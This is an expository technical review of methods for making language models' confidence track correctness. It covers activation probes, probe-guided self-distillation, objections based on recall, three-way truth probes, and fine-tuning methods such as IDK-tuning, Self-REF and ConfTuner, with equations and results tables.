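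They then tried reading the activations at seven positions in the trace. Only the last token before the answer came close to the best result on every model and dataset. At that point the model has finished its reasoning but hasn't yet written the answer.

The activations at that position and a given layer form a list of numbers $h$, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen3-14B. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

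$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

To fit the weights $w$, the team minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[-y_i \log p_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \frac{1}{C}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is small when the probe gives high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones. The second part penalises large weights. With 5,120 weights and only about 10,000 traces, the probe could otherwise fit patterns that arose by chance.

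The team fitted such a probe at every layer and chose among them using held-out TriviaQA questions, selecting layer 24 of 40 for Qwen and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral. A broad band of layers in the middle of each model worked about as well, though layers near the output did worse on other datasets. In an earlier version of the study, the team also used questions from two of the other datasets to choose the probe. Leaving those questions out didn't change the choice for Qwen and moved the choice for Ministral by one layer.

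A good score on held-out questions can mislead, so several controls are needed. One is to test whether a simpler method works as well. Xi and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to the length of the trace, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens. On the three datasets not used in training, this classifier's ECE averaged 0.332 for Qwen, compared with 0.062 for the probe. A nonlinear probe was not consistently better than the linear one.

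Leaving out traces that lack a readable confidence number could also bias the comparison towards either method. On one dataset, Qwen wrote such a number in only 72% of its traces. The team therefore also compared the methods on a common set of questions, and again with every missing number counted as 0. In all these comparisons, the average ECE of Qwen's probe stayed between 0.047 and 0.050, while the average ECE of its stated confidence was at least 0.40.

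In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a study of how models come to give wrong answers, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used two further checks. They trained a second probe of the same design on randomly assigned labels. If such a control does nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe's score reflects its flexibility rather than information in the activations. They also checked that the captured activations reproduced the model's own output. In an earlier version of the paper, they had applied a rescaling step twice at the last layer, so the activations gave the model's actual top token in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The mistake had distorted several numbers and one of their conclusions.

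### Probe scores and stated confidence

Xi and colleagues fitted the probe on TriviaQA alone, then tested it on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and 1,000 questions from each of three other factual question sets, with ten traces per question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. Each pair lists stated confidence first and the probe second.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
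| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 / 0.015 | 0.825 / 0.948 | 0.184 / 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 / 0.014 | 0.812 / 0.913 | 0.455 / 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 / 0.078 | 0.705 / 0.826 | 0.416 / 0.177 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 / 0.075 | 0.627 / 0.704 | 0.532 / 0.076 |

The probe did better on every measure and every dataset, for both Qwen and Ministral. Qwen still stated high confidence on questions it mostly got wrong, so the ECE of its stated confidence grew as the questions became harder. On EntityQuestions, Qwen was right about a quarter of the time, and the probe's scores reflected this even without being adjusted for the new questions.

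Adjusting the stated numbers was much less effective on questions unlike those used to fit the adjustment. The team used TriviaQA to fit a correction that maps each stated number to the share of answers that were right at that level. This lowered the ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, slightly better than the probe, but the average ECE on the other three datasets was still 0.274.

The result on SimpleQA-Verified is weaker than it looks. Qwen got only 6.6% of these questions right, so assigning every answer a 0.066 probability of being correct would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.06, better than the probe's 0.076. Choosing that number requires checking answers first, so the probe is still useful there, but mainly because it shows that the model is usually wrong.

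The probe's calibration also didn't transfer from trivia to mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, it still ranked Qwen's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. The scores must have been far too low, because 94% of the answers were right. Kadavath and colleagues had also found good ranking but poor calibration when they moved P(IK) from trivia to arithmetic. In terms of the uniformity condition, the ranking may transfer between these subjects, but a score of 0.6 doesn't indicate the same chance of being right in both.

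### Known questions and right answers

A probe can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A probe gives every answer to the first question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the second a score of 0.1. Over all 20 answers, the probe is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives all answers to the same question the same score, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

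Xi and colleagues' probes come fairly close to this pattern. On the 1,019 questions where Qwen's ten traces included both right and wrong answers, they measured how well the probe ranked the answers to each question. This within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Counting how often each answer appeared among the ten did about as well, at 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral. On SimpleQA-Verified, Qwen's probe was barely better than guessing, at 0.561.

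The probe was therefore of little use for choosing answers. When the team drew 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and took the one with the highest probe score, Qwen was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they took the most common answer. A better way of choosing could have scored up to 87.9%, the share of questions on which at least one of the 32 answers was right. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than taking the most common answer, with 45.8% right compared with 49.2%.

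This supports Kadavath and colleagues' suspicion that signals like P(IK) may mostly measure how hard a question is for the model. The result is more surprising here because the team read the activations after the model had finished reasoning. Such a probe can help decide whether to look something up, but not which of two conflicting answers to believe.

Besides needing only one trace, the probe still had one advantage over sampling agreement. It estimated accuracy better on the 13.4% of TriviaQA questions where its average score was far higher than sampling agreement. The model was right about 77% of the time on these questions. Sampling agreement underestimated this by 38 percentage points, while the probe overestimated it by about 8.

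### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Most users see only a model's text, so a probe can't help them directly. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to prepare training data, in a five-step method they call probe-guided self-distillation.

1. The team sampled 20 traces for each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions, 300,000 in all. They used a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, so that the traces would vary.
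2. A probe selected for these more varied traces scored each one at the last token before the answer.
3. A script multiplied the score by 100, rounded it, and wrote it over the confidence number after the answer. It also replaced any confidence numbers in the reasoning, but left the answer and all other words alone.
4. A filter removed traces that no longer made sense, such as one with the words "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. For each question, the team started with the trace whose score was closest to the question's average. They rejected traces with several confidence numbers in the reasoning, or with one that conflicted with the final number. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated how well the wording fitted the new number, and the first trace with top marks went into the training set.
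5. The team fine-tuned the base version of the same model, meaning the version before its developers had turned it into a reasoning model, on 10,000 of these traces.

In one example, Qwen was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training example has York with a confidence of 66. The method leaves wrong answers in the training data and changes only their confidence.

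In the last step, each token of the training text normally has equal weight. A trace can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and only a few for the confidence number, so Qwen might learn little about the number. The team therefore gave those few tokens three times the usual weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} w_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $w_t$ is 3 for the confidence number and 1 elsewhere. Ministral usually writes its answer and confidence twice, so it didn't need the extra weight.

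When Ministral was unsure, it tended to reason at length and give several conflicting confidence numbers, so only about 19% of its traces with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter. This left too few examples of low confidence in the training data. The team partly corrected this by balancing the final 10,000 traces, which lowered the average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105.

### How well the training worked

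The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, with averages over the other three datasets. "Sampling agreement" and "sampled accuracy" are models the team trained in the same way but with different labels. The sampling agreement label is how often an answer appeared among the samples for its question, and the sampled accuracy label is the share of those samples that were right.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
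|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated number | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Model trained on sampling agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Model trained on sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Model trained on each trace's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Model trained on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Probe, read directly | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

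The trained model's text thus contains most of the information the probe could read, though on new datasets it is less well calibrated than the probe. A model trained on the same kind of traces with the original confidence numbers had an ECE of 0.522 on the other datasets, so the better calibration came from overwriting the numbers. The trained model also answered slightly more questions correctly, 74.9% on TriviaQA compared with 72.9%. But the model trained on the original numbers gained about as much, so the gain came from starting with the base version rather than from the probe.

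The question-level variant gives every trace the average probe score of the 20 traces for its question. This averaging removes mostly noise, because the probe scores carry little information about differences between answers to the same question. The variant made a larger difference for Ministral, lowering the ECE on the other datasets from 0.140 to 0.089.

ConfTuner, covered in the next section, ranked Qwen's answers better on the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.815, but its ECE was slightly higher than the probe-trained models'. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence, but tuned these runs only lightly. After 437 training steps, the average stated confidence was still above 0.9.

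With ten samples per question, sampled accuracy estimated Qwen's true accuracy with a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score, yet it trained a worse model. To find out why, the team built two hybrid labels. One kept the probe's ranking of the traces but used the values from sampled accuracy, and the other kept the ranking from sampled accuracy but used the probe's values. On the other datasets, the ECE was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and 0.233 with the ranking from sampled accuracy, so most of the probe's benefit came from its ranking.

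Almost all of this benefit came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend only on what is in the model's activations. Suppose a model always gets a question wrong, but nothing in its activations distinguishes that question from ones it gets right. A label of 0 is accurate, but the model can learn it only by memorising that question, which doesn't help with other questions. The training data fit this explanation. On questions with almost no right answers, the model trained on sampled accuracy missed its own training labels by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the model trained on probe scores. They don't regard this as proof, and the experiment covered only Qwen.

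After training, the stated number tracks correctness much better, but the results don't show that the model gets this number by reading its own internal state. It learned to imitate scores that a probe had read from a different version of the model, and it might do so by recognising kinds of questions that tend to be hard. On TriviaQA, the trained model's numbers followed the probe's scores closely, with a correlation of 0.913 compared with 0.771 for the original stated numbers, but this agreement doesn't establish that one causes the other. Xi and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would be to change the trained model's activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether the stated number changes.

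The trained model's confidence estimates were also more coherent. The team asked each model for its confidence in several answers, at most one of which could be right, so the estimates should add up to no more than 1. They added up to 2.29 on average for the original model and 1.38 for the trained one.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on 40 knowledge subjects from MMLU, a broad exam, and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. The model trained on probe scores had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.109 for the one trained on sampled accuracy, and its confidence changed about half as much when the options were reordered. But on questions where Qwen chose the same wrong option in all four orders, the probe's score averaged 0.67, and the trained model's stated confidence was about 0.69.

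### The objection that activations reflect recall

Cheang and colleagues argue that this failure occurs because activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has associated with the subject, rather than whether the result is true. A probe that detects recall will then give high scores to both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" as Obama's birthplace.

To test this, they had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements from the database Wikidata, and found 8,787 errors. They then reran the model on each of these statements while blocking the internal connections through which later tokens draw on the subject's name. If this changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error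 from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row is a baseline that uses only the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, yet it performs almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors. A probe can evidently do well on these errors by detecting little more than how familiar the subject is.

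Training a model to mark its own errors had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering the ones it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those where it would have made an unassociated error, 28% of those where it would have made an associated error, and 29.5% of those it could answer correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the new questions that would have led to such errors. A model that learns to state its confidence from its activations probably has the same limit, however good its labels are.

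Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers arises because the team defined associated errors as those that depended strongly on the subject. They acknowledge this for the attention results. However, changing the activations at the subject's name and at the last token also affected the two groups similarly, and the team hadn't used those changes to sort the errors.

Probes remain partly useful despite this objection, because missing knowledge caused most of LLaMA's errors and a probe can detect it. That share was lower for popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often. In the most popular third, nearly three errors in ten were associated ones, which probes mostly miss. An AUROC of 0.69 is also better than guessing, though Cheang and colleagues consider it far too low to rely on. In the MMLU experiment, the probe's average score was 0.91 where Qwen consistently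 chose the right option and 0.67 where it consistently chose the wrong one. The lower score was still far too high for answers that were right only 4% of the time.

Low calibration error doesn't rule out the objection either. If one recalled answer in ten is false, a probe that detects only recall can give 0.9 to all of them and be perfectly calibrated. The same probe would be overconfident on subjects where false associations are more common, such as those with many popular misconceptions. The good results on new datasets therefore don't show how well a probe would do on questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

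Cheang and colleagues studied short completions by models that answered without reasoning first, and they did not test stated confidence. Reasoning might let a model notice that Chicago is only where Obama lived later, but the MMLU result suggests that this doesn't happen reliably.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A model's activations can contain the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson studied questions about people, books and similar subjects, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked whether they could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers when the model was about to write something else. They counted the token as decodable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

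They used three decoding methods. One applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer, another corrects for the differences between layers, and the third is a trained probe, with the random-label control described above. Each method recovered the right answer in a substantial share of the failures.

To explain why the model then writes another token, they compare the scores at the last layer. If $z_a$ is the score of the right token and $z_b$ that of its strongest competitor, the model picks the right token only when the margin is positive:

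$$M = z_a - z_b$$

The right token can thus have a clear trace in the activations and still rank below another token with more support. Part of that support may be unrelated to the question, because common tokens tend to start with an advantage. Removing the direction associated with token frequency changed which tokens the models chose, but it rarely restored the right answer. Raising the support for the right token to the level typical of correct answers was more effective, and in most of the models it put the right token first in the majority of failures. Even then, most of the full answers were wrong, because the models often followed a correct first token with the wrong words.

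Ruscio and Thompson call this decodability rather than knowledge or belief. Their method can't serve as a reliability marker, since they had to know the right answer to look for it. But it does show that "the model's activations contain the truth" is a different claim from "the model's activations show that this answer is wrong." Evidence for the first may not help anyone build a marker that works on questions whose answers are still unknown.

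### True, false and neither

The probes described so far classify answers as right or wrong. A probe for statements in general must also handle statements the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives an example with two invented places, "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku". A common type of probe averages the activations for true statements and for false statements, then measures where a new statement falls along the line between the two averages. It can classify such statements with very high confidence because its only possible outputs are true and false, so it can't indicate that there is no basis for either.

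Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three classes instead. Let $K$ stand for the information that the model has retained from training, $\phi$ for a statement and $\neg\phi$ for its negation, and choose a threshold $\zeta$ above 0.5:

- the statement is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$;
- it is false for the model if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$;
- it is neither if both probabilities are below $\zeta$.

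Under these definitions, a statement can have low support without its negation having support. A two-way probe can't distinguish these cases, because it sets the probability that a statement is false to 1 minus the probability that it is true.

They also question the labels that researchers usually train on. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a given model may never have learned where Bissau is. If it hasn't, using the sentence as an example of falsehood teaches the probe to associate falsehood with the activations the model produces when it lacks information. Xi and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because their labels record whether the model's own answers were correct. The method can still confuse ignorance with error, but a reliability marker should give both the same low score.

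Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built their own probe, sAwMIL, a set of linear classifiers for true, false and neither. It reads the activations at every token and learns which are most informative, rather than assuming that the last token holds all the information. It also uses held-out examples to measure how uncertain a verdict is, so that it can withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak. They tested it on 16 open models with three new sets of statements. The signal was often strongest in the third quarter of the layers, which is also where Xi and colleagues found their best probes. The signal for falsehood was not always the reverse of the signal for truth, and statements that were neither had a distinct signal. They suggest that a linear probe may not be enough for some models.

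### How far the boundary moves when the labels change

If a probe has found a robust signal for truth, its classification of ordinary true statements shouldn't depend much on how its makers labelled a few odd cases. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests this with sAwMIL on 16 open models. It uses true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each set also contains invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

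They first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they retrained it with one of the other groups relabelled as true, and counted how many actually true statements it no longer classified as true. As a control, they did the same with random numbers in place of activations. The table gives these counts as a share of all the true statements in the test set.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
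|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Statements from fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random numbers | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Invented statements moved the boundary most in every subject, though for cities they had hardly more effect than random numbers. For word meanings the effect was very large. The original probe had recognised only about 70% of the true statements, so the loss of 32.7% is nearly half of those it had got right. The word-meanings set also contained the most invented statements, about 3,500 compared with 2,500 true ones. That probably contributed to the result but can't explain all of it, since relabelling about 2,400 fictional statements in the same set had far less effect.

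Dies and colleagues describe the losses as beliefs that the model retracts. But the models stayed the same and only the probe's labels changed, so the experiment measures how much a probe's classifications depend on its builders' choices. A probe's training set will usually contain true statements that the model never learned, and the model may represent these much like invented ones. Anyone who labels them all as true may accidentally move the probe's boundary in the same way as the deliberate relabelling did.

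Dies and colleagues also tested the models without probes. They asked whether each true statement was true, false or neither, first on its own and then after 100 invented or fictional statements presented as things to believe. As with the probes, invented statements had the largest effect, but the order of the topics was reversed. Models changed their verdict on 36.3% of the true statements about cities, 27.1% of those about medicines and 21.4% of those about word meanings.

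The probes and the models' answers disagreed even before any of these changes. The original probes classed 94% of the true statements about cities as true, while the models chose "true" for 61% when asked directly. For word meanings the figures were 70% and 40%. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the models had to answer with a single letter and seven of the 16 had not been trained as chatbots. Whatever the cause, probing a model and questioning it would on average have given different results for at least three in ten of the true statements about cities.

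## Training the model to mark its answers from labelled examples

Xi and colleagues took their training labels from a probe. A developer can instead grade the model's answers against reference answers and train the model on those grades. This may not take much data. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, found that training on a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform methods that only prompt a model for its confidence. The developer still has to decide what to record about each answer and what form the marker should take.

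### Choosing a label

Suppose a model answers the question "When and where was Marie Curie born?" ten times. All ten correctly give Warsaw, but only six give the right year, 1867. Three give 1868 and one gives 1870. If an answer counts as correct only when both parts are right, six of the ten are correct. The labels for these answers depend on the labelling scheme.

| Scheme | Labels |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, for each answer | 1 for six answers, 0 for four |
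| Accuracy over all samples | 0.6 for all ten answers |
| Sampling agreement | 0.6 for answers with 1867, 0.3 for 1868, 0.1 for 1870 |
| A verdict on each claim | 1 for "Warsaw" in all ten; 1 for the year in six, 0 in four |

Right-or-wrong labels look crude, but they can teach a model to state probabilities. If the model gives all ten answers the same confidence $c$, its average Brier score is

$$0.6(1-c)^2 + 0.4c^2 = (c-0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

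which is lowest at $c = 0.6$. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best to state 0.6, although no single label has that value. A model that can tell them apart does better by giving the six right answers a higher number. The developer also needs only one answer per question, as long as there are enough questions for the chance in each label to average out.

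With sampled accuracy as the label, the model is trained on 0.6 directly, but it learns only how likely it is to get the question right. The answers 1867 and 1870 get the same label, so the model can't learn to prefer one. This may matter little in practice, since Xi and colleagues' probes also carried little information about differences between answers to the same question. Sampling agreement can be measured without a reference answer, but the model then learns how consistent its answers are, and an error it makes every time gets a label of 1.

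Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to several of these substitutes for a right-or-wrong label in *ConfTuner*. Sampling takes more computation and adds random noise, and labels based on another model's judgement of confidence carry that model's biases. Giving every question in a group the group's average accuracy assumes that the questions are equally hard.

Sampling noise matters most when a developer turns a sampled score into a yes-or-no label. If a model gets a question right one time in five, five sampled answers will all be wrong about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). A rule that labels a question "unknown" when all five are wrong would often mislabel this one.

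### How grading errors reach the marker

Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer is correct, and the model learns that decision along with its mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones. A question that the model gets right with probability $p$ will then have an average label of

$$(1-a)p + b(1-p)$$

For the question about Curie, a grader that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones lowers the average label from 0.6 to 0.42. A model that learned these labels perfectly would be underconfident, and a test with the same grader wouldn't reveal the underconfidence.

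*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), by researchers at Naver Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST, shows how much the grader can matter. The team trained Llama 3.2-3B to add an "I don't know" token to answers when it lacked the knowledge, using labels from three graders. One required an exact match with the reference answer, another measured overlap in wording, and the third was a language model, Gemma-3 12B. The table gives results for general questions (HaluEval), then medical questions (MedQA).

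| Grader | Agreement with a human | Training questions labelled unknown | Correct answers marked "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63% / 71% | 67% / 88% | 25% / 49% |
| Overlap in wording | 82% / 84% | 50% / 80% | 15% / 38% |
| Language model | 93% / 94% | 48% / 67% | 11% / 22% |

Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so more questions counted as unknown and the model learned to doubt more of its correct answers. The size of the difference is less certain, because one person graded the 100 sampled questions used to calculate the agreement figures, and Gemma also scored the final results, which favours the model trained on Gemma's labels.

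Grading individual claims is harder still. A reference answer can settle the year of Curie's birth, but a paragraph about her life may contain claims that no reference covers. In the SYNTH test, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted many of the claims. A developer who labels all such claims false will teach the model to doubt facts that are missing from an encyclopedia.

### An "I don't know" token in continued pre-training

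A developer can avoid grading answers by using ordinary text, where the next token serves as the label. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did this with a method they call IDK-tuning. They added an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continued its pre-training. Normally, the training target puts all the probability on the actual next token. If the model's top choice is wrong, IDK-tuning moves a share $\lambda$ of that probability to the new token:

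$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{correct token})}{P(\text{top choice})}\right)$$

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", but after "of" the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Germany" and 0.1 to "France". Then $\lambda$ is 0.4, so the target becomes 60% "France" and 40% the new "I don't know" token. The factor of one half ensures that the new token never gets a larger share of the target than the correct one. When the model's top choice is right, an extra penalty discourages the model from putting any probability on the new token.

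$\lambda$ measures how far the correct token fell behind the top choice, not how uncertain the model is, although Cohen and colleagues call it an uncertainty factor. If the model gives 0.9 to "Germany" and 0.01 to the correct token, "France", $\lambda$ is almost at its maximum even though the model is very confident. This could be useful, since confident errors are the most important ones to mark. A more serious problem is that many sentences have several reasonable continuations, so the model also learns to express doubt when it has only failed to guess the author's wording. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to tokens such as the names of people and places.

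They trained Mistral-7B on about a billion tokens and tested how well it completed factual sentences. In the table, precision is the share of attempted completions that were right, and recall is the share of all sentences completed correctly. The original model attempted every sentence, so its precision and recall are the same.

| Test | Original model | Precision after training | Recall after training |
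|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the model made far fewer errors without giving fewer correct answers. On PopQA, its precision more than doubled, but the number of correct answers fell by over two fifths, which seems too much to call a "small loss" of knowledge, as the abstract does. The model had trained on general text rather than questions, so the gains carried over to a new kind of task.

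Another method did almost as well as IDK-tuning. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning and abstains unless one group has a majority. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 60.6 for IDK-tuning. The main advantage of IDK-tuning is that it needs only one answer per question after training.

The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the training error enormous. At the worst point, the larger of the two got none of its next-token predictions right.

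### Confidence tokens after the answer

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, label complete answers instead. In their method, Self-REF, the model first answers a set of training questions. A script adds a "confident" token after each correct answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, and the team fine-tunes the model on the labelled answers.

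Training on text that contains the model's wrong answers could teach it to repeat them. Self-REF therefore leaves the words of a wrong answer out of the training loss. The model still receives them as input and learns to follow them with the unconfident token, but training doesn't make it more likely to write them.

After training, the model's confidence in an answer is

$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}$$

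If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, $c$ is 0.75. A developer can then choose a threshold and send every question with a lower $c$ to a larger model.

Chuang and colleagues tested Self-REF with Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the small models and Llama3-70B-Instruct as the large one. They used two sets of general and science questions, a set of mathematics problems and a set of medical exam questions. When the same share of questions was sent to the large model, Self-REF consistently gave higher accuracy than the four alternatives. Two of these asked the model for its confidence, and two used the probability of its answer.

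They also removed the correct option from half the questions in two multiple-choice tests. Low confidence from Self-REF was a better sign that no option was right than low confidence from the other methods, even though the models had not trained on such questions. This is some evidence that the tokens work in unfamiliar situations, though the subjects and format were the same as in training.

These results show discrimination rather than calibration. The thresholds were set so that a chosen share of questions, such as 5% or 10%, fell below them, so only the order of the scores mattered. A reliable order is enough for routing, but it doesn't justify reading a score of 0.75 as a probability.

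### Weighting the training by what the model knows

Fine-tuning on facts that a model has never learned may itself encourage it to make things up, because it learns to give specific answers without having the knowledge behind them. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tries to reduce this problem and train a marker at the same time. The team sampled five answers to each training question and took the share that Gemma judged correct, $k$, as a measure of the model's knowledge. Each question then had a weight in training of

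$$w = \frac{5k+1}{6}$$

A question the model always got right had a weight of 1. A question it never got right had a weight of 1/6, and the team also added the "I don't know" token to the end of its reference answer.

The table compares this method with R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts questions into known and unknown, with no levels in between.

| | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
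| Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy, weighted training | 29.8% | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Correct answers marked, R-Tuning | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Correct answers marked, weighted training | 11% | 22% | 4% |
| Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Wrong answers marked, weighted training | 56% | 51% | 22% |

Weighted training marked far fewer correct answers, but it also missed more errors. On SciQ, it left nearly four in five wrong answers unmarked. The small loss of accuracy came from the token rather than the weights. With the weights but no token, average accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.0% for the full method.

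Weighted training puts the token after the correct answer to a question that the model got wrong, whereas Self-REF puts it after the model's own wrong answer. Because weighted training never places an "I don't know" token after an actual error, the model can learn which questions tend to be too hard but isn't trained to recognise a bad answer.

This may help to explain some odd results on unfamiliar data. The team tested the model on three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. On two of them, it used the token more often on the unanswerable questions. In RefuNQ, for example, it did so on 67% of the unanswerable questions and 47% of the answerable ones. On the third set, SelfAware, it used the token on 16% of the unanswerable questions and 42% of the answerable ones. R-Tuning also got the order wrong on SelfAware. Perhaps the models had learned to react to obscure facts, and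 an unanswerable question needn't involve any.

### Numbers trained with a tokenised Brier score

A single token can't distinguish 60% from 90% unless the reader has access to its probability. ConfTuner trains a model to write a number after its answer. For each possible confidence from 0 to $N$, let $q_i$ be the probability that the model writes $i$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training error, which Li and colleagues call the tokenised Brier score, is

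$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number from these probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning would treat 59 and 5 as equally wrong when the target is 60, but this score penalises 5 much more.

Li and colleagues prove that the score rewards an accurate number. For a fixed chance of being right, the expected error is a weighted average of the errors for the individual numbers, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the number with the smallest error. The calculation for the question about Curie shows that this is the number closest to the true chance, so the model should write 60 for that question.

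They trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, with one graded answer per question. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. In the results below, figures for the other sets are averages over all four, and each pair of figures lists the original model's first.

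| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.68 |

Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. The proof identifies the best possible number but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that data, architecture and the course of training also matter. On TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, Llama's AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. We would expect this if Cheang and colleagues' objection is right, because a model recalls a popular error much as it recalls a fact.

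The choice of training questions also affected calibration. When the team trained Llama on mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.128 to 0.075, but its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.041 to 0.231. A developer should therefore train on the subjects that users will ask about.

Accuracy usually fell a little after training. Llama's went from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 74.4% to 72.0% on TriviaQA. The trained model's confidence scores were still useful for choosing which answers to route to GPT-4o. When GPT-4o revised the answers with the lowest scores, accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher using the trained Llama's scores than using the original model's, for the same number of revisions.

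Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Over the five sets, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and a slightly higher AUROC. Kapoor and colleagues also found that capable models could learn to estimate the reliability of other models' answers. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so a marker can evidently track correctness quite well without using the internal state of the model that produced the answer.

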